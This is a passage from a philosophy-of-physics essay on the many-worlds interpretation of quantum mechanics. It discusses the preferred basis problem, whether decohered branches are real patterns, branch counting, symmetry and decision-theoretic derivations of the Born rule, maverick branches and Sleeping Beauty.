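where the right-hand side is the average of the force F over the wavefunction. Newton's law would instead require F(⟨x⟩), the force at the average position. For a narrow packet the two nearly agree. Suppose, in convenient units, that F = −x³. A bell-shaped packet |L⟩ of width 0.01 centred at x = 1 has an average force of −1.0003, where Newton's law requires −1. A similar packet |R⟩ at x = 3 has an average force of −27.0009 instead of −27. Now take an equal superposition of both. Its average position is 2, where Newton's law requires −8, but its average force is −14. The superposition as a whole therefore does not move like a particle at 2. It contains two patterns that each move like a particle, one starting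 from 1 and the other from 3. Saunders recommends describing this as a superposition of things, as one speaks of two beams of light and not of one beam that points in two directions.

Suppose the particle is a pointer whose surroundings record its position. One can still expand the total state in other ways, for instance using |L⟩ + |R⟩ and |L⟩ − |R⟩ for the pointer, but both paths remain in the state, and each new term contains both. Under a linear equation, the parts of any sum evolve without affecting one another, so independence alone does not distinguish the worlds from these terms. Only the narrow packets also follow a simple law involving a few large-scale variables.

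These variables do not have to be positions and momenta. Saunders relies on what Gell-Mann and Hartle called a quasiclassical domain, a set of decoherent histories in which a few coarse-grained variables nearly obey a closed system of equations. The set may include histories that break the equations, but their total weight is negligible. Physicists have derived, in ways that fit this scheme, the equations of fluid flow and of Brownian motion, the jitter of a pollen grain in water. Saunders adds that the equations of such a domain could in principle be quite unlike those of classical physics. The same wavefunction might then contain several families of worlds, and on Dennett's criterion each of them would be real if its laws were good enough. The pattern view therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer to the basis problem, and requires only that the answer include worlds like ours.

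In 2026 Wallace still defends this view. He describes a world as a part of reality that resembles the ordinary Earth and evolves independently of the other parts. Earth and Mars are worlds in the same sense, because each interacts strongly with itself and hardly at all with the other. He accepts that describing the branches requires choosing large-scale variables, that this choice is partly arbitrary, and that the number of branches is therefore indefinite.

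Wallace earlier imagined a tall stack of thin slabs of matter to show that arbitrary boundaries can enclose real things. Forces in the stack reach across several thousand slabs, and creatures extend through many of them. One can divide the stack into layers much thicker than the reach of the forces. The position of the cuts is arbitrary, but what happens deep inside one layer hardly affects the next, and the creatures there are no less real. Butterfield's *Some Worlds of Quantum Theory* discusses whether branches can go without a precise definition. This seems acceptable as long as nothing else in the theory depends on where the cuts fall, but it is less clear that probability meets this condition than that objects such as tigers do.

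### Which quantity holds our records

Barrett (2004), in *The Preferred Basis Problem and the Quantum Mechanics of Everything*, denies that choosing a basis can be a matter of convenience. In the theories he considers, the choice determines which physical quantities have definite values, and so which physical facts there are. Those facts must include our measurement records, so not just any quantity will do. A definite total angular momentum for all the sheep in Austria, for example, would not explain how Barrett remembers his e-mail password. Nobody knows which quantity would explain such records. The usual candidate is the positions of particles, but mental states may depend more directly on the energies of complex systems, and in a relativistic field theory there may be no particles to have positions.

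Many physicists hope that the environment will make the choice. Barrett makes three demands on any rule of this kind:

- Its defender must show that picking this rule from the many possible ones is less arbitrary than simply picking a quantity.
- The rule must make definite the quantity on which our mental states in fact depend, and must keep our records definite even when a changing environment changes the selected quantity.
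- The theory needs a further law for how the value of the selected quantity changes over time.

Barrett's main targets are theories that add definite values to the wavefunction. The best known is David Bohm's, in which particles always have positions and the wavefunction guides their motion. In such a theory there is one actual set of values, and every observation has to show up in it. Barrett explores the opposite approach, in which every quantity always has a definite value, so the right one is certain to be included.

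The third demand does not apply to the pattern view, because the view does not single out one actual value and the Schrödinger equation already governs all the branches. The view meets the first demand only if Dennett's criterion is a general principle of science. If Everettians need the criterion just for quantum mechanics, then adopting it amounts to picking a rule.

The second demand is harder to meet, but Everettians do not have to name the quantity. A single branch can contain ink marks, electric charges in a memory chip and connections between neurons. *The Classical Stance* (Mulder, 2024) quotes a 2001 reply by Wallace, who argues that a system that processes information has to store memories, and that only states favoured by decoherence make lasting ones. Our memories should therefore be among those states, whatever form they take. This is a good answer for records, but it covers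 experience only if experience depends on lasting records.

Barrett's remark about convenience conflicts with Saunders's analogy less than it seems to, because both hold that we do not decide what the facts are. For Saunders, the wavefunction already contains all the facts, so choosing a basis cannot add or remove any, whereas in a theory like Bohm's the chosen quantity is part of reality in addition to the wavefunction.

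Barrett's later work examines what Everett was claiming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everett's Relative-State Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* notes that Everett never described his theory in terms of many worlds. Everett asked whether his theory was "empirically faithful", a standard that Barrett (2015), in *Pure wave mechanics and the very idea of empirical adequacy*, interprets as a weak form of agreement with experience. Barrett (2016), in *Quantum Worlds*, treats worlds as something one may postulate to explain definite records and the usual statistics, and considers other options. Barrett (2019), in *Typical Worlds*, suggests that Everett's theory needs several significant auxiliary assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wallace does not claim to be reconstructing Everett's opinions, so this history doesn't refute him. But it makes it harder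 to present the worlds as simply the result of reading Everett literally.

### Special dynamics and real things

Mulder accepts that decoherence makes some states dynamically special, but he objects that this does not make them more real. He compares the matter with special relativity, in which all observers in uniform motion are equivalent. In one state of motion, the microwave radiation left over from the early universe has the same intensity in every direction. That makes this state of motion physically special, but nobody infers that descriptions from it are truer than others. Similarly, he argues, patterns in one basis are not more real than patterns in another just because interference nearly vanishes in that basis.

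Saunders could accept the comparison, since the radiation is there whichever standpoint one describes it from, and he makes the same claim about lawlike branches. What he cannot get from it is a reason to ignore all the other patterns. Mulder's example of a useless pattern is the water of the Bosphorus together with your right toe. In one sense this exists, because its parts do, but no science has any use for it. Mulder therefore distinguishes a weak sense of "real", which covers everything in the wavefunction, from a strong sense reserved for macroscopic objects. Dennett's criterion takes us from the weak sense to the strong one, and according to Mulder it relies on three assumptions:

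- If the mathematics of a pattern in the wavefunction matches that of a classical world, no further rule is needed to connect the concepts of the two theories.
- Usefulness is what selects some patterns over others.
- Whatever plays the role of a classical object is a classical object.

The first of these is more doubtful for worlds than for tigers. A tiger is a pattern of atoms in ordinary space, whereas the wavefunction of many particles is defined on an abstract space with a huge number of dimensions. Mulder mentions a proposal by Wallace and Christopher Timpson that would reduce this difference by assigning quantum states to regions of ordinary spacetime.

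Everettians can best answer the second assumption by replacing "useful" with something that does not refer to users. Dennett had already said that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them all, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, offers a more exact condition. His example is a bouncing ball. Let B be the height of one bounce, A the height of the next, and D the arrangement of the ball's molecules. The molecules matter to A, but once B and the way the ball bounces are known, D adds almost nothing:

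P(A | B and D) ≈ P(A | B).

Franklin says that things emerge when they take part in new regularities that screen off the lower-level detail, and that B screens off D in this way. This is a stricter requirement than matching the mathematics. For slow objects, ordinary mechanics matches a theory with an invented speed limit of 1,000 metres per second, but nobody would say that a new kind of object had emerged.

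Decohered branches pass Franklin's test because, given the large-scale state of one branch, the other branches make almost no difference to what happens in it next. The average position of |L⟩ + |R⟩ fails the test. It is 2, the same as for a single packet at 2, but the average force is −14 for the superposition and about −8 for the single packet, so the average position does not screen off the details. This difference does not depend on anyone's interests. The test assumes that small interference terms are negligible, however, and Dawid and Thebault (2013), in *Many Worlds*, deny that appealing to emergent structure can rescue the Everettian use of decoherence.

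Mulder could reply that screening off is just another fact about dynamics, and ask again why it should make something real. The question has little force for tigers and phonons, because it is hard to say what else being real would mean for them. But Mulder observes that no philosopher ever needed to write down Dennett's criterion to show that temperature is real. In his view, quantum mechanics is not yet understood well enough for the worlds to count as an ordinary case of emergence. He grants that the worlds are real if the three assumptions are accepted, and that accepting them may be worthwhile.

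### Why experience goes with the stable states

Hemmo and Shenker ask why our experience should go with the patterns, even if the patterns are real. The state of a brain that has read a pointer can be written as a sum of localised states or, equally well, as a sum of delocalised ones. They argue that nothing in the state space and its dynamics explains why people experience the localised states rather than the delocalised ones, or the whole superposition at once. In their view, Dennett's criterion is an additional high-level law that bridges this gap. In *The preferred basis problem in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) argue that coarse-graining does not help, because some coarse-grained quantities decohere and others do not, and we would still need to explain why experience goes with those that do.

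One Everettian reply, which extends the point about memory, is that creatures whose thoughts depended on unstable states could not remember, learn or survive, so evolution would not have produced them. Hemmo and Shenker answer that the laws of physics do not depend on who survives. They argue that the brain is in a superposition now, and that it would just be bad luck if we experienced the unstable states now and died as a result.

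The physicist Lev Vaidman, a defender of many worlds, has a reply that does not depend on evolution. He says nobody experiences anything in an instant, because identifying an experience takes about a tenth of a second. Mulder cites a calculation by Zeh, Erich Joos and others that air decoheres a dust grain a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, a trillionth of the time Vaidman gives. A neuron in warm fluid presumably does not stay coherent much longer than the grain, so an unstable state would be gone long before anyone could have an experience in it. The reply removes the appeal to luck only if an experience is a process that takes time and depends on how the brain's states lead to one another.

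That condition is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among perceptions, other mental states and actions. If functionalism is true, a brain in a superposition of believing "up" and believing "down" contains two processes, each with an ordinary belief. No process in it has a blurred belief, because nothing in it plays that role. Rewriting the state in another basis does not create such a process.

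Hemmo and Shenker reply that functionalism does not remove the need for extra structure. Hilary Putnam, who helped to found functionalism, observed that it is compatible with dualism. They go further and claim to prove that anything with a functional property that is not identical to a physical one must also have some non-physical property. Wallace would presumably reject the dualism, since he holds that someone with unlimited computing power could derive every fact about tigers from the microscopic facts. Hemmo and Shenker do not accept that science as a whole supports him. He cites temperature as a pattern that is real because it is useful, but they think that where thermodynamics has been successfully explained, it has been strictly reduced, and strict reduction does not need usefulness as a criterion for what is real.

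Their proof does not depend on quantum mechanics. If it works, it applies equally to a classical brain, so it is not an objection to many worlds in particular. Barrett similarly concedes in his 2004 paper that even classical mechanics can explain what we observe only if experience depends on some physical quantity. Hemmo and Shenker can still point out that Bohm's theory and collapse theories have laws that single out the states we experience, whereas Vaidman himself wrote that without collapse "we must add a postulate to connect to our experience".

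In his 2026 chapter, Wallace lists Hemmo and Shenker's work among discussions that judge the Everett interpretation by prior philosophical views. He thinks philosophers should instead revise such views to fit successful physics, as they would if relativity conflicted with a theory of time. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the worlds because they conflict with a theory of emergence. But Hemmo and Shenker also deny that the physics by itself implies the worlds, and the success of the physics cannot settle whether it does.

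The dispute affects the main advantage claimed for many-worlds, that it adds nothing to quantum mechanics. Hemmo and Shenker first concluded that many-worlds is no more economical than its rivals, but in 2022 they wrote, more cautiously, that this depends on what has to be added. A functionalist about minds has to add very little, because explaining a memory by what neurons do already relies on the same assumption. For someone who rejects functionalism, the link between experience and stable states is a separate law, and it counts as an addition just as Bohm's particle trajectories do.

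## Counting branches, weighing them and locating oneself among them

If the list of branches is partly a matter of choice, a rule that assigns probabilities to branches may give different answers for different lists. Arbitrary boundaries could therefore be a problem for probability, even though they are harmless when we describe an object such as a tiger.

Suppose the atom in the spin measurement has amplitudes √(2/3) for "up" and √(1/3) for "down". The branch weights are the squared amplitudes, 2/3 and 1/3, and under the Born rule these are the probabilities. But both branches exist, and someone who counts them will give each a probability of 1/2. If a more detailed description of the surroundings divides the "down" branch into nine branches that differ in where a speck of dust lands, counting gives "up" a probability of 1/10, while its weight is still 2/3. If the nine "down" branches have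 equal weights, each has 1/27, and together they still have 1/3. The weights add up because the branches are orthogonal.

### Why the number of branches is indefinite

Wallace points out in his 2026 chapter that a description at one scale may contain 100 branches and a more detailed one 10,000, and that neither is the correct one. If one keeps dividing the branches, they eventually begin to interfere, but there is no sharp point where this starts. The ratio of "up" to "down" branches need not converge either, since more detail may multiply the "up" branches by 50 and the "down" branches by 200. He concludes that there isn't even an approximate fact about how many worlds there are.

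Counting has a further problem if the nine-way split comes from a later measurement that someone performs only after getting "down". That measurement then changes the probability of the earlier "up" result from 1/2 to 1/10. Saunders concludes in his 2021 chapter that naive counting is not a coherent probability rule. One can repair it by dividing probability equally at each split, so that "up" keeps 1/2 and the nine later branches get 1/18 each.

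Saunders (2022) objects to this version too in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*. Suppose an experimenter slowly turns the device until its axis lines up with the atom's spin. The weight of "down" falls smoothly to zero, but its share stays at 1/2 until the alignment is perfect, then jumps to zero. No real alignment is perfect, so the shares would never depend on the atom's state.

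Not everyone rejects branch counting. Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* defends a rule called Indexed Branch-Counting, arguing in part that it makes people's beliefs about their own location more accurate, and addresses the objection from vagueness. The rule conflicts with the Born rule, and Khawaja regards this conflict as a problem for the Everett interpretation.

Saunders himself proposes counting only branches of equal weight. If each branch has a weight of 1/3,000, "up" divides into 2,000 branches and "down" into 1,000, so two thirds of the branches contain "up". A smaller unit of weight changes the totals but not the ratio, apart from rounding errors. He took the method from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1879 made the states of a gas countable by dividing them into cells of equal volume. The unit cannot be arbitrarily small, because very fine histories stop decohering, but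 longer histories allow smaller units.

In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* (2024), Saunders treats the quantum state as a superposition of finitely many decohering microstates, all of which exist, so probabilities are actual frequencies. His rule sizes branches by weight, so one might object that it is bound to return the weights. Saunders replies that amplitude determines the branching structure itself, unlike, say, the number of four-leaf clovers in a branch. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) argues in response that his rule follows neither from his frequentist view of probability nor from the postulates of quantum mechanics. The rule gives stable ratios without a definite total, which is a reasonable answer to Wallace. But it presupposes a set of decoherent histories and still needs a reason for treating equal weights as equally probable, for which Saunders uses a symmetry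 argument.

### Symmetry arguments for the Born rule

Zurek's symmetry argument uses what he calls envariance, short for environment-assisted invariance. Take equal amplitudes first, and let the environment record the result:

(|↑⟩|E↑⟩ + |↓⟩|E↓⟩)/√2.

Exchange |↑⟩ and |↓⟩ in the atom alone, and the state becomes (|↓⟩|E↑⟩ + |↑⟩|E↓⟩)/√2. Then exchange |E↑⟩ and |E↓⟩ in the environment alone, and the original state returns. The probabilities follow in three steps:

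- At the start "up" always accompanies E↑, so both have the same probability, p.
- Changing the atom does not affect the environment, so E↑ still has probability p. It now accompanies "down", so "down" has probability p.
- Changing the environment does not affect the atom, so "down" keeps probability p. But the state is now the original one, in which "up" has probability p as well.

Each result therefore has a probability of one half. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, one divides the heavier term. Let |E↑⟩ = (|e₁⟩ + |e₂⟩)/√2 and write |e₃⟩ for |E↓⟩. The state is then

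(|↑⟩|e₁⟩ + |↑⟩|e₂⟩ + |↓⟩|e₃⟩)/√3.

If a further system records which of the three e's occurs, the same kind of exchange shows that the three terms are equally probable. Two of them belong to "up", so its probability is 2/3. If "down" has already split into nine branches of weight 1/27, "up" can be divided into eighteen branches of the same weight, which again gives 18/27, or 2/3.

The argument assumes that the terms have probabilities, that these depend only on the state, and that nothing done to the environment changes the atom's probabilities. Nadia Blackshaw and Alexander Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, report that Arthur Fine and Maximilian Schlosshauer identified four implicit principles that need more justification. The argument also assumes a factorisation and a choice of terms. With equal amplitudes, it also works for |+⟩ and |−⟩, and would assign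 a probability of one half to each of two "branches" that have no definite pointer reading. Envariance can therefore assign probabilities to branches only once they have been identified, and Zurek uses pointer states to identify them.

Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll (2018) ask what an observer should believe about her own location. After Alice's device has measured an atom but before she looks at the result, she may know the entire universal wavefunction and still not know which branch she is on. This is called self-locating uncertainty. Sebens and Carroll's principle is that her beliefs about her location should not depend on what is happening elsewhere. In the quantum form of the principle, her degree of belief about a detector's outcome should depend only on the reduced density matrix of herself and the detector.

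Two set-ups have equal amplitudes and a separate screen. In the first, the screen shows a heart when the detector reads "up" and a diamond when it reads "down". In the second, the screen is wired the other way round. The reduced density matrix of Alice and the detector is the same in both set-ups, so she should be equally confident of "up" in both. The matrix of Alice and the screen is also the same, so she should be equally confident of a heart in both. But a heart means "up" in one set-up and "down" in the other, so "up" and "down" must be equally likely. The argument extends to unequal weights by dividing the heavier branch, as in Zurek's argument. The principle also excludes naive counting, because a nine-way split of distant dust in the "down" branch does not alter the matrix of Alice and her detector and so cannot reduce her confidence in "up" to 1/10.

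Adrian Kent replied in 2015 that two observers in identical quantum states are one observer. Until some effect of the result reaches Alice, there is only one Alice, and she has nothing to be uncertain about. Sebens and Carroll assume that the whole world splits at once, with everyone in it. If decoherence produces the branches, it is more natural to say that a split spreads outwards from the device as other things interact with it.

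Lev Vaidman's version avoids this objection. Alice falls asleep before the measurement, and the result determines which of two identical rooms she wakes up in. By then her body has interacted with different surroundings, so there are two Alices, and neither knows which room she is in. But David Albert and Peter Lewis object that uncertainty after the measurement comes too late to explain how Alice should have bet before it. Both versions require branches with definite detector readings before any question of probability arises, and Sebens and Carroll's also requires specifying when an observer splits.

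The decision-theoretic approach, which Deutsch began in 1999 and Wallace developed, concerns how a rational person should choose among bets if every result occurs on some branch. When results have equal amplitudes, she should not care which one carries the prize. Further axioms extend this to unequal amplitudes, so that she ranks bets by their average payoff under the Born rule. Under one axiom, she is indifferent to splitting itself when all the resulting branches have the same reward. This excludes naive branch counting, but critics such as Peter Lewis deny that rationality requires the axiom. The approach needs branches that contain agents and rewards, though not a definite number of branches. Kent doubts that precise decision theory can apply to such loosely defined branches.

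### Does decoherence already assume the Born rule?

Every derivation above assumes that decoherence has already separated the branches. But decoherence is never complete, because tiny overlaps remain between the environment's states. David Baker in 2007, Kent in 2010, and Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault in 2015 asked what justifies an Everettian in ignoring these overlaps. The usual reason is that a small squared amplitude means a small probability. This reason relies on the Born rule to obtain the branches, so using those branches to derive the Born rule is circular.

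Franklin agrees that this would be circular, but he argues that interference is negligible for dynamical reasons. His example is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn whose motion is chaotic. By one calculation, interference would make an isolated Hyperion depart from its classical motion in less than 20 years. In simulations of a simpler chaotic system, coupling to an environment suppressed the interference and restored nearly classical behaviour. Sunlight alone should be enough to do this for Hyperion. The prediction that Hyperion moves classically matches what observers see, and it is not a probability. The calculations use squared amplitudes to take averages, but Franklin says squared amplitudes cannot be probabilities before decoherence, when amplitudes can still cancel. He compares them to the weights used to find a ball's centre of mass.

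*Decoherence and Probability* (2024) sides with Dawid and Thébault against Franklin and Saunders. Franklin's difficulty is that the Schrödinger equation is linear, so multiplying a branch by even 10⁻²⁰ changes nothing about how it evolves. A leftover term may therefore have little effect on a large branch and still contain a strange world of its own, a possibility that Baker considered. Even then, the classical branches exist and can be found without the Born rule. But the claim that we should not expect to be in the leftover terms does require the Born rule or some replacement. Dawid and Thébault's charge therefore does not refute the emergence of classical worlds, but it does count against using decoherence to show that nearly all observers live in them.

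### Maverick branches and missing records

If physicists measure 200 atoms, each with a weight of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down", there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, or about 10⁶⁰. Most contain about 100 "ups", because more sequences have 100 than any other number, but almost all the weight belongs to sequences with about 133. Most branches by count are therefore mavericks, in which physicists would find the wrong frequencies and reject the Born rule.

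In *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems*, Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026) found that something may happen to such branches without any added rule. They modelled an isolated system with two broad alternatives, labelled 0 and 1. Alternative 1 has twice as many dimensions (mutually orthogonal states) as alternative 0, and a weak random interaction connects the two. The team solved the Schrödinger equation numerically for up to 60,000 dimensions, followed histories of up to 200 time steps, and grouped the histories by how many 1s each contained.

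The groups in which about two thirds of the steps were 1s remained decoherent. Groups far from this proportion regained interference, and some overlapped almost completely with another group. Since only decoherent histories leave reliable records, Strasberg and colleagues suggest that maverick branches exist but cannot be detected. They note that this resembles the economist Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which leftover interference from heavy worlds destroys the observers in very light ones, and counting the surviving worlds gives roughly the Born rule. But discarding the lightest histories would not be enough in their model, because the weights of individual histories were not concentrated on those with the right frequencies.

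The same work also describes a "branch selection problem". A space with D dimensions can hold at most D exactly orthogonal states, and so at most D perfectly reliable records, but it can hold vastly more states that are only nearly orthogonal. If the overlap between two histories is typically D^(−α), where α is at most 1/2, any two histories are easy to tell apart, but the small errors accumulate when there are many. Once there are about D^(2α) histories, even the best possible measurement identifies the right one at most about 85 per cent of the time. If α were 1/4, a space of a trillion dimensions would reach this point with only a million histories. All these histories look equally classical, so something must determine which of them have observers with reliable records. Choosing a coarse-graining and a basis of records does not solve this problem.

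Strasberg and colleagues call the consequences for many worlds speculative. Their random interaction lacks the locality of real forces, and nobody knows whether the universe has finitely many dimensions or whether such long histories matter in it. They also acknowledge that reading small overlaps as decoherence may already presuppose the Born rule, and they regard deriving the rule as an open problem.

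The model's size also matters, because interference returned when the histories far outnumbered the dimensions (2²⁰⁰ versus 60,000). A laboratory with 10²³ particles has at least about 2 to the power 10²³ dimensions, which is ample room for the records of 200 measurements. If the model is a guide, a physicist's records of maverick results would therefore stay intact for a very long time, so the finding does not yet explain why we don't see such results ourselves.

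### Sleeping Beauty among the branches

Self-locating uncertainty also arises outside quantum mechanics, in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because there are three possible awakenings and only one of them follows heads.

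Peter Lewis argued in 2007 that believers in many worlds must be halfers about Sleeping Beauty. He reasoned that in both Sleeping Beauty and quantum branching, a person has several successors and does not know which one she is, so the same treatment of probability should apply to both. In a version with branches instead of two days, a second quantum measurement after tails sends Beauty to one of two identical rooms with equal weights. The three awakenings then have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the Born rule gives heads 1/2. Indifference among the three awakenings would give heads 1/3, but that is naive branch counting.

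David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà replied in 2009 that one can be both an Everettian and a thirder. In their favor, a split divides the weight of a branch, but waking twice does not. In the original puzzle, both awakenings after tails are on the same branch, each with its full weight of 1/2, so the three awakenings have equal weights and heads gets a credence of 1/3. This reasoning uses branch weights and the number of awakenings within a branch, which is definite, and doesn't require counting branches.

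A similar confusion can make any evidence seem to favour many-worlds. Suppose an atom has weights of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". In a one-world theory, these are the probabilities of the two results, whereas in many-worlds it is certain that someone sees each one. If that certainty is treated as a probability of 1 for each result, seeing "up" favours many-worlds by a factor of 1.5 and seeing "down" by a factor of 3. Ten "downs" in a row would favour it by a factor of 59,049. This reasoning is wrong because the two results are exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to 2.

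Darren Bradley argued in 2011 that learning a result on a branch is like drawing a sample from a population. The evidence is that I see "up", rather than that somebody does. If my chance of being on that branch equals its weight, many-worlds gives "up" a probability of 2/3, just as the one-world theory does, so seeing "up" favours neither theory. Alastair Wilson agreed about this in 2014, although he rejected Bradley's halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty. Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold (2010) reached a similar result for someone who is undecided about whether the world branches and who treats weights in a branching theory as she would treat chances in an ordinary one. All of these arguments require weights and a division into branches with definite results.

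Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, according to which one's own existence favours theories with more observers. Applying it to branches would require a total count, because the advantage of many-worlds would depend on how many copies of each observer it contains. Wallace says there is no such number. Saunders's rule does not provide one either, because it fixes only ratios within a single quantum state. Adding up branch weights instead always gives 1, so branching gives many-worlds no advantage.

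Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, tries to avoid both counting and weighting branches. If life is extremely improbable in any one history, then a theory with a single history makes the existence of life surprising. In a theory with many histories, life need only occur in some of them. Baxter sets the preferred basis problem aside and assumes only that many-worlds, if it works at all, supplies many roughly classical histories. The argument also requires that life's rarity depend on how events unfold rather than on the laws of nature, since branches ordinarily share the same laws.

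Baxter considers the objection that the explanation is too easy if life has only a minute weight, and replies that a typical observer uses weights to know what to expect, whereas the question here is why there are any observers. But "life exists somewhere" resembles "someone sees up", which turned out to be the wrong description of the evidence. The two cases differ because an observer can find either "up" or "down" but can never find a lifeless world. That difference is also the usual reason for not treating life as evidence, and Baxter's argument depends on rejecting that reason. Even if we reject it, an infinite universe with a single history would explain life equally well, as Baxter grants.

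The argument also probably cannot ignore weights altogether. The Schrödinger equation spreads wavefunctions so widely that almost any arrangement of matter has some tiny amplitude. If every such component counted as a history, there would be histories with life under almost any laws. Baxter therefore needs the histories with life to be real branches, with stable records and little interference. If life is rare enough, their weight could be smaller than the interference that physicists neglect when they identify branches, and Hanson expects worlds with so little weight to be mangled.
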